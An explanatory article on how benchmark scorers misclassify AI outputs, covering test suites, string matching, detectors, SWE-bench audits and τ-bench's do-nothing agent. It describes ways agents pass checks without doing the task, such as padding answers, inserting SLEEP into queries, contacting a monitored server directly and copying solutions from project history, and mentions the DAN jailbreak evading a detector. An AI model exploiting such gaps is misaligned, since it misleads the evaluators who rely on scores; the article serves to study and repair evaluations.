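# Misclassification in AI evaluation: how pass criteria, automated scorers and thresholds distort benchmark results

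## How a benchmark turns an output into a pass or a fail

Misclassification in AI evaluation happens when a benchmark records a success as a failure, or a failure as a success. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for an AI system, together with a procedure for scoring its outputs. The public usually sees the result as one percentage, such as "the model solves 40% of the tasks". That percentage measures how often a scorer returned "pass". The scorer (a short program, a second language model or sometimes a person) makes mistakes, so the percentage can differ from the share of tasks the model solved.

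Even infrequent scoring mistakes can matter. A scorer that correctly rejects nine in ten wrong answers can nearly triple the reported score on a difficult benchmark.

### From prompt to percentage

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark for AI agents that work at a computer's command line. Each task is a small folder of files, and version 2.0 has 89 tasks. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task has four parts: a written instruction, a container (a sealed-off computer system for the agent to work in), a suite of tests, and a reference solution that shows one valid approach.

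Suppose the instruction asks the agent to repair a program that won't compile. The agent types commands, reads the error messages, tries again and eventually stops. Its output is the state in which it leaves the container, which a test suite then checks. One test might check that the compiled file exists, and another that the program prints the right result for a sample input. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), which gives results on an earlier version of the benchmark, states that a task counts as a success only if the final state satisfies every predefined assertion. An agent that passes nine of ten tests therefore fails the task. The score is the percentage of tasks that succeeded, so an agent that passes 31 of 89 tasks gets 34.8%.

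The intended standard in that example is what the task's author wanted, a program that works. The pass criterion is the written rule for which outputs count as a success, here that all the assertions hold. The scorer is whatever applies that rule and returns a pass or fail, here the test suite. The criterion can fail to match the intended standard, and the scorer can fail to apply the criterion correctly.

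Other benchmarks follow the same steps with a different scorer. Inspect, the open-source evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), includes several, listed in UK AISI's *Scorers*. One checks whether the target answer appears anywhere in the model's output, another requires the whole output to match, another compares mathematical expressions for equivalence, and another uses a second language model to judge whether the answer is right. Most of these return "correct" or "incorrect", which become 1 and 0, and their average is the accuracy.

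The choice of scorer can determine whether an answer passes. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of automatic answer-checkers, compared how different checkers treat identical inputs. Acceptance of answers in scientific notation ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the checker and its settings, and two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of cases. Each checker behaved as its designers intended, but they had rarely documented the differences, and people reporting benchmark results almost never state which configuration they used.

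A scorer sometimes returns no verdict, which is different from returning a wrong one, and benchmarks differ in how they handle this. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four answers: one correct, one incorrect, one where the scoring code crashed, and one where the grading model's reply was unreadable. If the run continues after the crash, Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, because only the first two answers enter the calculation. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests scoring programs written by language models, records "no valid decision" separately from wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, but gives it zero credit.

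### Two questions about a pass

A benchmark score supports a claim about capability only if two conditions hold, which *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls outcome validity and task validity. Outcome validity holds when a positive result is equivalent to success at the task, where success means that the output does what the pass criterion was written to require. Task validity holds when success at the task is equivalent to having the capability that the benchmark claims to measure.

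Their example of a broken first link is SWE-bench Verified, which gives agents real software issues from GitHub and passes any patch that gets through a set of unit tests. The tests miss some edge cases, so a wrong patch can pass. Earlier work they cite found that agents passed without a correct patch on 5.2% of the tasks and that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong.

The second link breaks in τ-bench, where an agent plays a customer-service worker. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer wants to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise that it can't be done. Zhu and colleagues ran an agent that returned only empty responses, and it scored 38%, ahead of an agent built on GPT-4o. Its empty responses correctly left the ticket unchanged, but an agent can do that without knowing anything about airline tickets.

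The two problems are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. If the τ-bench criterion had read "the agent tells the customer that the fare rules forbid the change", passing an agent that said nothing would clearly be a scoring error. Whether one blames the verdict or the task therefore depends partly on how fully the criterion states the intent. Anthropic describes the opposite case, in which a model "failed" an evaluation as written but found a better solution for the user. Neither problem is rare. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven had flaws in task validity.

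Misclassification is a failure of outcome validity. Better scoring fixes it, but does not help when an agent can pass a task without the skill the task is meant to test.

### Success checks and detectors

Scorers come in two kinds, and the same sort of mistake pushes the score in opposite directions depending on the kind.

A success check looks for evidence of success and passes an output when it finds it. The Terminal-Bench test suite is one. Setting its verdict against the truth gives four cells:

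| Success check | Output meets the standard | Output does not meet the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Finds success: "pass" | Correct pass | False pass |
| Finds no success: "fail" | False fail | Correct fail |

False fails are also common, though false passes get most of the attention. For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of end-to-end physics research, task contributors reviewed one leading model's runs to explain its failures. They found that nine of the 168 runs (5.4%) had produced correct results but were marked as fails. A review meant to explain failures is a good way to find false fails, but it would miss most false passes.

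A detector looks for a particular event, such as a refusal or a harmful answer, and raises a flag when it finds one. Safety evaluations use detectors heavily. In garak, an open-source tool that probes language models for weaknesses, a flag goes by the name of a "hit", and garak's *FAQ* explains that a hit registers the attempt as a failure. An attempt without a hit therefore counts towards the passing percentage. That gives a different table:

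| Detector | The event occurred | The event did not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Flag: "fail" | Correct flag | False flag, which is a false fail |
| No flag: "pass" | Missed event, which is a false pass | Correctly left alone |

In one of garak's own examples, a well-known jailbreak prompt (an attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules) tells the model to play a character named DAN, and one detector searches the response for that name in brackets. If the model goes along with the harmful request but leaves out the label, the detector finds nothing and garak reports the attempt as a pass.

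A success check that misses successes makes a system look worse than it is, while a detector that misses unsafe behavior makes it look better. A detector that stops working altogether can therefore go unnoticed, because the system gets a perfect safety score. When a success check stops working altogether, the system scores 0%, and somebody will probably investigate.

The terms "false positive" and "false negative" are confusing because authors define "positive" differently. For Zhu and colleagues, a false positive is an undeserved pass. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) treats an unmet criterion as the positive case, so a false positive there is good work that the scorer rejected. The safest convention is to use "positive" for whatever the scorer looks for, which is success for a success check and the event for a detector. "False pass" and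 "false fail" mean the same thing for both.

### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

Three ratios from these tables do most of the work.

A scorer tests outputs for a property, such as correctness. Its sensitivity is the share of outputs with that property that it marks as positive. If 300 outputs are correct and a success check passes 285 of them, its sensitivity is 95%. Specificity is the share of outputs without the property that the scorer marks as negative, so a check that rejects 630 of 700 wrong outputs has a specificity of 90%. Precision is the share of positive verdicts that are correct. This check passes 285 correct outputs and 70 wrong ones, so its precision is 285 out of 355, or about 80%.

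Measuring any of them takes reference labels, which are verdicts (usually from careful human review) that one is prepared to treat as the truth.

The first two measures describe only the scorer. Precision also depends on the material being scored, which people often overlook. The standard illustration comes from medicine. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* applies a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity to two groups of 1,000 people. Where half the group has the disease, a positive result is right 82% of the time. Where 5% has it, the same test finds 45 of the 50 sick people but also flags 190 of the 950 healthy ones, so a positive result is right only 19% of the time.

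When a detector's results are used to calculate a pass rate, its sensitivity and specificity can be confused. A detector's sensitivity is the share of failures, such as harmful answers, that it catches. If the same scorer is treated as a judge of passes, that share becomes its specificity, and its former specificity becomes its sensitivity. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* avoids the ambiguity by reporting precision and recall (another word for sensitivity) separately for hits and for passes.

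### What the scorer will report

If we know a success check's sensitivity and specificity, we can calculate the score it will produce for any true rate (the score that error-free scoring would give).

Passes come from two places. A fraction of the outputs equal to the true rate is good, and the check passes those with a probability equal to its sensitivity. The remaining outputs, 1 − true rate of them, are bad, and the check wrongly passes those with probability 1 − specificity. Adding the two gives:

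measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this equation to language models that grade other models. Solving the equation for the true rate gives a way to correct a published score. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen and notes its recent use in medicine, for instance in using imperfect tests to estimate how common COVID-19 was.

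Here is what the check with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity reports on 1,000 outputs. The fractions are expected values.

| True rate | Correct passes | False passes | Measured rate | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 855 | 10 | 86.5% | 1% |
| 30% | 285 | 70 | 35.5% | 20% |
| 5% | 47.5 | 95 | 14.25% | 67% |
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 10% | 100% |

At a true success rate of 30%, the score is 5.5 points too high, an error many readers would accept. At a true rate of 5%, the score is about 14%, and two out of three passes are false. A system that can't do any of the tasks still scores 10%.

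Hard benchmarks suffer most because only wrong outputs can falsely pass, and a hard benchmark produces many of them. It produces few correct outputs, so false fails offset few of the false passes. At a true rate of 5%, out of every 1,000 outputs, the check wrongly fails 2.5 good ones and wrongly passes 95 bad ones. The errors also make systems harder to compare. If one system truly solves 1% of the tasks and another 3%, their measured pass rates are 10.85% and 12.55%, so a threefold difference looks small.

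Lee and colleagues show that the bias changes sign at a true rate of (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 66.7% for this check. The score is too high below that rate and too low above it.

Dücker and colleagues built a scorer that sits almost exactly at that point. They had investment bankers judge 2,464 rubric criteria (small yes-or-no requirements) on the work of AI agents, with a senior reviewer settling the labels. By those labels, the agents met 66.3% of the criteria. The scorer, which used Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judging model, wrongly rejected about 111 criteria and wrongly accepted about 115. Its pass rate would therefore be 66.4%, nearly the same as the reviewed figure, although some 9% of its verdicts were wrong.

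That is mostly luck. The counts imply a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 86%, and at those rates the two kinds of error cancel out when the true share is 67%, the crossover. With the same error rates, the scorer would have reported about 30% for a weaker agent that truly satisfied 20% of the criteria. When Dücker and colleagues replaced the Gemini model with OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, wrong rejections rose by 155 and wrong acceptances fell by 92, which lowers the reported share to 56% for the same work. The two versions showed no clear difference on F1, which combines precision and sensitivity in one number. So a good F1 doesn't show how far off a score is, or in which direction.

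For a detector, the formula gives the flag rate, and the pass rate is 1 minus that. If 200 of 1,000 answers are harmful and a detector has 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity, it flags 120 harmful answers and 8 harmless ones. The measured pass rate is then 87.2%, while the true rate is 80%. If only 5% of the answers are harmful and the detector has 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, false flags outnumber missed harmful answers, and the measured pass rate is 85.75%, while the true rate is 95%. Which error occurs depends largely on where the designer sets the detector's threshold, the cut-off between flagging and not flagging.

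All of this assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the scorer is used on new material. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats them as stable for practical purposes but acknowledges that differences between populations can shift them. Such shifts probably matter more for AI outputs. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, 93.0% of one checker's failures on inputs within its stated scope were due to whitespace and punctuation, so a model with tidy formatting would in effect face a better scorer. Wrong answers on a hard benchmark may also be more plausible than those on an easy one, or easier to reject, so a specificity of 90% measured on an easy benchmark is only a guess for a hard one.

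## Writing a check for success, and how it goes wrong

A program can compare two pieces of text, run some code or look up a value in a database. It can't directly determine whether a bug is gone or a customer got the right answer, so whoever writes a success check must choose a proxy that the program can test. Each of the usual proxies has its own typical false passes and false fails.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of yes-or-no questions for people who build or use benchmarks, covers many of these problems. Zhu and colleagues compiled it from earlier bug reports, software-testing practice and their own experience of building benchmarks. They used it to assess ten benchmarks, and ran experiments to estimate how much each flaw they found changed the scores. Their figures describe the benchmarks as of 2025, and some of the benchmarks have had repairs since.

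### String matching

String matching compares the text of an answer with a reference answer. The strict version requires the two to be identical. If the reference is "42 km", it rejects "42 kilometres" and "The distance is 42 km". Substring matching looks for the reference anywhere in the answer. It accepts "The distance is 42 km", but also "It is certainly not 42 km", "40 km, 41 km or 42 km" and "142 km".

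WebArena, a benchmark in which agents operate websites, uses both versions alongside other checks. Zhu and colleagues found that its substring matching lets an agent pass even if it pads the right answer with irrelevant material. They also found that the language model judge accepted an empty reply on tasks whose right answer is "N/A". They estimate that these flaws inflate measured performance by 1.4% to 5.2%.

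WebArena can also fail a run that gave an acceptable answer. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 failed WebArena runs and judged that string matching had rejected an acceptable answer in five of them. In one of these runs, the agent had correctly listed which five of the top ten posts on a books forum recommended a single book.

Most repairs consist of deciding in advance which differences matter. The check can convert the answer and the reference to a common form before comparing them, so that equal dates match in any format and equal quantities match however the unit is spelled. It can also reject answers that list several candidates. The instruction should state any format the check relies on. Earlier work cited by Zhu and colleagues found that unstated assumptions about format lowered measured performance by 5.3%. Dong and colleagues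 cite WebArena Verified, a repaired edition of WebArena released in 2025, for this type-aware matching.

### Unit tests

Unit tests run the submitted code on inputs chosen beforehand and compare the results with the expected ones. SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub issues that a developer has already resolved with a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to a project's code. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes two groups of tests that the agent's patch must pass. Tests in the first group fail on the original code and must pass once the patch is in place. Tests in the second group pass on the original code and must keep passing, which shows that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The agent doesn't see either group.

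Requiring the first group to fail beforehand is useful because a test that passes on the faulty code can't show that anyone fixed it. Developers often skip this step in ordinary work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance problems that coding agents fixed in real projects, found that for most fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code.

Unit tests miss any fault on an input they never try. The study that found wrong patches passing on 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks also found them passing on 7.7% of tasks in SWE-bench Lite, another version of the benchmark.

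The false fails occur because a developer writes the tests to check one particular fix, and the tests can depend on details that nobody outside the project would know. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the developer's fix included a new function named `get_annotation`. The tests import that function, but the issue text doesn't mention its name, so a working solution that uses a different name fails before the tests check its behavior. In a task from sympy, a mathematics library, the original pull request fixed three separate issues with one function, but the benchmark's description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that issue and then failed the tests for the other two.

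Both examples are from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which calls the first kind of test "narrow" and the second "wide". OpenAI later renamed them "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts". The second new name places the fault in the task description instead of the test, but changing either the description or the test could fix the mismatch.

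### Two audits of SWE-bench

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to fix problems with SWE-bench. It had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, three engineers per problem, and kept 500 that seemed fair. The 2026 audit re-examined the 138 of these that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team re-checked every issue they raised. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws: 35.5% had overly strict tests, 18.8% had tests for things the description left out, and 5.1% had other problems.

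That is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which by this estimate left only about 2.7 percentage points of improvement to measure.

GPT-5.2 still solved 31 flawed tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, which required an unmentioned parameter named `edit_only`, the model wrote in its reasoning that the real project had added such a parameter at about that version. An overly strict test can therefore give an advantage to models trained on the original fix, which is worse than lowering every model's score.

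The 59.4% figure can't be applied to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI chose the 138 audited tasks for being hard to pass. This selection also makes the audit poor at finding overly lenient tests, which occur mainly in tasks that models pass. OpenAI gives no figure for lenient tests or for how often the reviewers agreed with each other. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

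OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, withdraws that recommendation. In this audit, an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. The flagged tasks then went through two parallel reviews. In one, AI agents with access to the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher then made the final decision. In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed a judgment before seeing the filter's analysis.

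| Review of the 286 flagged tasks | Tasks judged broken | Share of all 731 | Tests too lenient (share of all 731) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents, then a researcher | 200 | 27.4% | 4.1% |
| Five engineers per task | 249 | 34.1% | 9.4% |

The last column counts the tasks where too little testing was the main problem, and one review's count is more than double the other's. Where the agent review had assigned a category of flaw, the engineers' judgments overlapped with it in 74% of cases. OpenAI doesn't report how often the five engineers agreed with each other. The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so the audit can't show how readily they would call a sound task broken, or how many broken tasks the filter missed.

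Most of the flaws tend to cause false fails. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one from the OpenLibrary project, where the instructions specify one space but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

Yet the best models scored 80.3% on these tasks, which is higher than the share of tasks that were sound. That score means passing 587 tasks. If 531 tasks are sound, as the agent review implies, a model with that score passed at least 56 of the 200 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it passed at least 105 of 249. Lenient tests explain some of those passes, and lucky guesses about unstated requirements may explain others. Models probably also copied some solutions. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026,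 after finding that some models took the solution from the project's history. When the firm replaced it with a different benchmark, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

SWE-Bench Pro tried to prevent false fails by adding a requirements section to each task, with details of the original developer's solution. According to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, these sections often include details that the tests never check, so an agent can ignore those requirements and still pass.

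A more direct way to repair a test suite is to run it on several solutions whose quality is known. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) evaluates AI-written tests this way, using pools of correct and incorrect patches for the same issue. A single reference solution can't reveal an overly strict test, because the test was written to fit it. Suppose a suite passes 17 of 20 correct patches and 4 of 20 incorrect ones. Its sensitivity is 85% and its specificity is 80%, so at a true success rate of 30%, the measured rate would be 39.5%. The individual errors also show what to change. If the three rejected correct patches all failed on a function's name, the author can put the name in the instructions or test the program from the outside. If the four incorrect patches that passed all mishandle empty input, the suite needs a test for that.

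### Passing the tests and getting merged

A patch can pass well-written tests even if the project's maintainers (the developers who decide what goes into the code) would reject it. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, has twice compared test results with maintainers' judgments.

In METR's *Research Update*, an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and found none that could be merged without changes. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, and one of those was a false pass because it lacked core functionality. More common problems among the four were inadequate tests written by the agent, poor documentation and bad formatting. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a test-passing patch usable.

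Four is a very small number, and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) improves on both points. Four active maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches that five AI models wrote for 95 tasks. They weren't told whether a patch came from a person or a model. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

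METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% acceptance gets 50%. This treats the maintainers as a scorer with 68% sensitivity and perfect specificity, which seems reasonable if maintainers reject good AI patches about as often as good human ones, but nobody has checked whether they do. The models' test scores were on average 24 points higher than their merge scores after the adjustment, and 35 points higher without it.

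Only part of the 24 points is scorer error, judging by the reasons the maintainers gave for each rejection. They rejected some patches because they didn't resolve the issue or broke other code. These are false passes, because SWE-bench's tests are supposed to catch both problems. They rejected others for poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's style. The tests were never meant to measure style, so a pass for such a patch is correct by the benchmark's standard. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of these problems, and points out that human developers normally get feedback and a second try.

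The difference in standards also helps explain why one of METR's figures seems to contradict OpenAI's audit. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. OpenAI selected tasks that o3 struggled with and asked whether the tests would reject working code. METR asked whether the maintainers would merge the code, and by that standard, failing a patch that works but is badly written isn't a false fail.

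A merge doesn't prove that a patch works, either. *Merged, Not Measured* examined 30 merged performance fixes. Nine didn't significantly speed up the program or made it slower, and nearly half changed its behavior on inputs that the tests didn't cover. Among pull requests without third-party approval in the five projects it covered, maintainers merged 61% of those from humans but only 12% of those from agents. Trust in the author probably affects these decisions, an influence that METR's blinded review avoids.

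In METR's comparison, merge scores appeared to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrinks and is no longer statistically significant when METR includes only the models that were the best at their release. The newest model in the comparison is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap between the two scores is unknown for current models.

### Randomized tests against a reference program

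Randomized testing, or fuzz testing, uses randomly generated inputs instead of hand-picked ones. The check runs both the submitted program and a trusted reference program on each input, and the submission passes if their outputs match. The check can easily try thousands of inputs, but they vary only in the ways that the input generator's author thought of.

ReLU, a simple function common in neural networks, returns a positive number unchanged and returns zero for anything else. If the generator draws only negative numbers, a program that always returns zero will match the reference no matter how many inputs are tested. If each number has a 50% chance of being positive, the same program has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten tests.

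KernelBench, which asks models to write fast programs for graphics chips, had a less obvious gap of this sort. Its test generator varied the numbers in the input arrays but not their shape or memory layout, so a program that would fail on arrays of another shape could pass. Zhu and colleagues re-examined a set of programs from earlier work and found that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points. That is the largest overestimate they report from incomplete testing of code, though it comes from one set of programs and could be smaller for others. It is unclear whether the maintainers have since widened the generator's range of inputs.

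A check can also fail correct programs. Two correct programs that add the same decimal numbers in different orders often get slightly different results, so an exact comparison would reject one of them. The check therefore needs a tolerance, but a wide tolerance lets inaccurate programs pass. If the reference program has a mistake, the check also fails every submission that doesn't share it.

The fix is to list every property of the input that can vary, such as value range, data type, shape and memory layout, and have the generator vary all of them, including extreme cases. Inputs that can't affect the output are useless, as the ReLU example shows. A quick way to find gaps in the check is to write a few deliberately broken programs and see whether it rejects them.

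### Inspecting the final state

When an agent's job is to change something, such as a booking or a system setting, the check usually compares the resulting files, database records or parts of a web page with the expected end state, regardless of how the agent got there.

A check that looks for a trace of success will pass anything that leaves that trace. CVE-Bench measures whether agents can break into vulnerable web applications. In one of its attacks, the attacker adds a SLEEP command to a database query so that the database pauses only if a guess about its contents is true, then uses the delay to tell whether the guess was right. The benchmark checked for this attack by searching the database log for the word SLEEP. An agent could therefore pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated performance by 32.5 percentage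 points.

They found a second flaw because agents succeeded suspiciously often at one type of attack in trial runs. The agents had to make the web application contact a forbidden server, but the check only recorded that somebody had contacted it. The agents were on the same network, so they could contact the server themselves. Blocking this direct contact lowered success rates by 10 points. Zhu and colleagues repaired both flaws as part of the study, and report that the checklist reduced CVE-Bench's overestimate by 33 points in all. The separate figures of 32.5 and 10 add up to more than that, so they presumably overlap or refer to different sets of runs.

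A state check can also miss damage. If it covers only the new booking, an agent that makes the booking but deletes someone else's will pass. And an agent can pass by doing nothing when the correct end state is the same as the starting state, as the empty responses on τ-bench showed.

False fails occur when a check accepts only one of several valid end states, or when the environment it depends on changes. OSWorld gives agents tasks on a desktop computer, and many of its browser checks locate an item by its position in a web page's code. Changes to website layouts later broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered the score of the best open-source agent of the time by 28 percentage points. That figure looks more like an upper limit, because 13 of 46 is 28%, so the agent would have to have succeeded at every broken task to lose that much.

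A better state check accepts every end state a successful agent could reach and verifies that nothing else changed. Using a frozen copy of the websites prevents drift. If that isn't possible, regularly running a known correct solution will show when a task has broken. OSWorld has a repaired edition, OSWorld-Verified, but such repairs don't catch every error.

### How often a fail is wrong

In July 2026, Dong and colleagues audited 150 runs that had been marked as fails, 57 from OSWorld-Verified and 93 from four web benchmarks. They sampled runs across agents and, for OSWorld, across types of application. For each run, they asked whether the agent had really failed, had succeeded without the check recognising it, or had faced an impossible task.

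Two language models from different companies, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, labelled every run using the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' answers. These were the 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure, plus 30 on which they agreed. If the two groups agreed on a label, it became final; otherwise, a majority vote decided. The remaining 46 runs kept the verdict the models had agreed on.

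| Benchmark | Failed runs audited | False fails | Broken tasks | Unclear | Share of fails that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

The 15.3% (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%) combines two problems. In 10.7% of the runs, the check recorded a false fail. In another 4.7%, the task was impossible, usually because a search engine had shut down or required proof that the visitor was human. The agent didn't complete those tasks, so the check correctly failed them and a better check wouldn't help. WebArena and AssistantBench have the same share of wrong fails, but for different reasons.

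Most benchmarks had 23 or 24 runs, so their individual rates are rough. The labels are also uncertain. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, which were deliberately the difficult ones, the two human groups gave the same verdict 85.6% of the time, and the share of false fails ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% depending on who was judging. Without screenshots, one model found 8 false fails instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

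Correcting false fails raises a score more when a benchmark has more fails. If 10.7% of fails are false, the correction would add 6.4 points to a reported score of 40%, but only about 1 point to a score of 90%. A full correction would also subtract false passes, which Dong and colleagues' audit can't estimate because it sampled no passing runs. The true score could therefore still be lower than the reported one.

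### Strict or lenient

Some fixes remove false fails without letting any bad work pass, such as stating the required function name or correcting a description that asks for one space when the test requires two. Dong and colleagues advise benchmark authors to accept every solution that the task's wording allows, verify each constraint that it imposes, and try the check on both good and bad examples before release.

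After that, a trade-off between sensitivity and specificity usually remains. For example, a strict check might have 85% sensitivity and 99% specificity, while a lenient one has 99% sensitivity and 85% specificity.

| True success rate | Strict check reports | Lenient check reports |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.2% | 19.2% |
| 50% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| 95% | 80.8% | 94.8% |

A strict check is nearly exact on a hard benchmark, where a lenient one is useless, and the reverse is true on an easy benchmark. A benchmark becomes easier as models improve, so the better choice of check can change. A test suite that rejects some good solutions has little effect on the score while models solve 5% of the tasks, but years later it can account for most of the remaining failures. This is roughly what happened to SWE-bench Verified.

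How strict the check should be also depends on what the score is for. A company that wants to claim its agent can replace a person's work should use a strict check, because false passes would make the agent look more capable than it is. A lenient check is more cautious when testing whether a model can break into computer systems, because a false fail would hide a danger.

An evaluator can also run both the strict and the lenient check and have a person read the outputs on which they disagree. Suppose that half of 1,000 outputs are good and that the lenient check passes everything the strict one does. The strict check passes 430 outputs, 5 of them bad, and the lenient check passes 570 but fails 5 good ones. The person then has 140 outputs to read. If they judge all 140 correctly, only those 5 false passes and 5 false fails remain, and they cancel out to give the correct score of 50%.

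## Scorers that pass whatever is not flagged

A detector passes an output by default whenever it doesn't find the event it looks for, so a pass means only that the detector flagged nothing.

Suppose a company wants to know whether its customer-service agent gives refunds that its rules forbid, and a scorer goes through 500 conversations without flagging any. That supports the claim that the agent gave no forbidden refunds only if four things are true:

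1. The scorer ran. If it crashed on a conversation, it flagged nothing there.
2. It could see the relevant evidence. A scorer that reads only the agent's messages will miss a refund that the agent issued through a payment tool.
3. It had a category for the event. A scorer that has to choose between "rude", "off-topic" and "fine" has nowhere to record a refund.
4. Its findings reached the verdict. If the final report counts only conversations that ended in an error message, the scorer's flags can't change it.

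If any of these is false, a conversation with a forbidden refund can get the same result as one without. Each has been false in a published evaluation.

### An agent that does nothing

An agent that gave empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks because τ-bench checks only the final state of the database and, for some tasks, whether the agent's replies contain required text. If the right response is to decline and the task has no required text, an empty response gets the same score as a proper refusal.

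Zhu and colleagues found that 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks have this problem. Their do-nothing agent passes the same tasks every time, so it also looks perfectly reliable. Its score is the same whether passing a task requires one success in several attempts or success in all of them. An agent that put the whole database in its reply scored slightly higher, 40% on airline tasks and 9.6% on retail tasks, because it also passed tasks whose required text was something as simple as "4".

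Some real agents did worse than the one that did nothing. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results for 14 models and settings on 50 public airline tasks, all with the same agent software. At least seven scored below 38%, including GPT-5 at 30% and DeepSeek R1 at 10%. R1 passed five tasks, so if 19 of the 50 need no change, it failed at least 14 that it could have passed by doing nothing. On those tasks, it presumably made changes that the airline's rules forbid, or its runs ended early.

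The higher scores are hard to interpret too. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, which is 27 passes. Up to 19 of these could be tasks that need no change, so it passed between 8 and 27 of the 31 tasks where the agent has to do something, a success rate of 26% to 87%. Reporting the two groups of tasks separately would remove this uncertainty.

Later versions of the benchmark changed both the scoring and the tasks. *τ²-Bench* (2025) splits the criteria into four categories: the state of the database, the information the agent conveyed, conditions written in plain language, and required actions. The last category could fix the problem, because a task could require the agent to look up the booking before declining. Papers differ on how the airline and retail tasks use these categories. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) says that a pass depends only on the database and the required information.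 *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a check of required actions as well, and notes that refusal is still the right response in many tasks. If such a task requires neither information nor an action, an agent can still pass it by doing nothing.

Other revisions corrected the tasks. *SABER* (2025) released a repaired edition because wrong annotations and underspecified tasks were lowering scores. Princeton's leaderboard has a *Benchmark* page for a reduced set of 26 airline tasks, which excludes those with known faults in their grading or descriptions. τ³-Bench followed in March 2026, according to Barres, one of the benchmark's developers. Sierra, the company that publishes it, credits outside audits with many of its corrections, which include fixes to wrong expected actions. Such corrections mostly prevent false fails. They do little about the do-nothing agent, because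 the tasks it passes are ones where the database should stay unchanged.

A scorer that looks for forbidden actions can have the same gap. Im built a very simple one that checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether a change occurred. If neither is true, it assigns the label "correct refusal". A do-nothing agent would get this label on every task that called for no change. The check is useful as a minimum for other scorers to beat, which is how Im uses it, but it can't distinguish refusing from doing nothing.

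### Jailbreak tests that count missing refusals

A jailbreak test sends a model harmful requests, usually disguised, and reports the attack success rate, the share of requests for which the attack worked. The simplest scorer is keyword matching. It checks each answer for phrases typical of refusals, such as "I cannot", and counts the attack as successful if it finds none, even if the answer doesn't help with the request.

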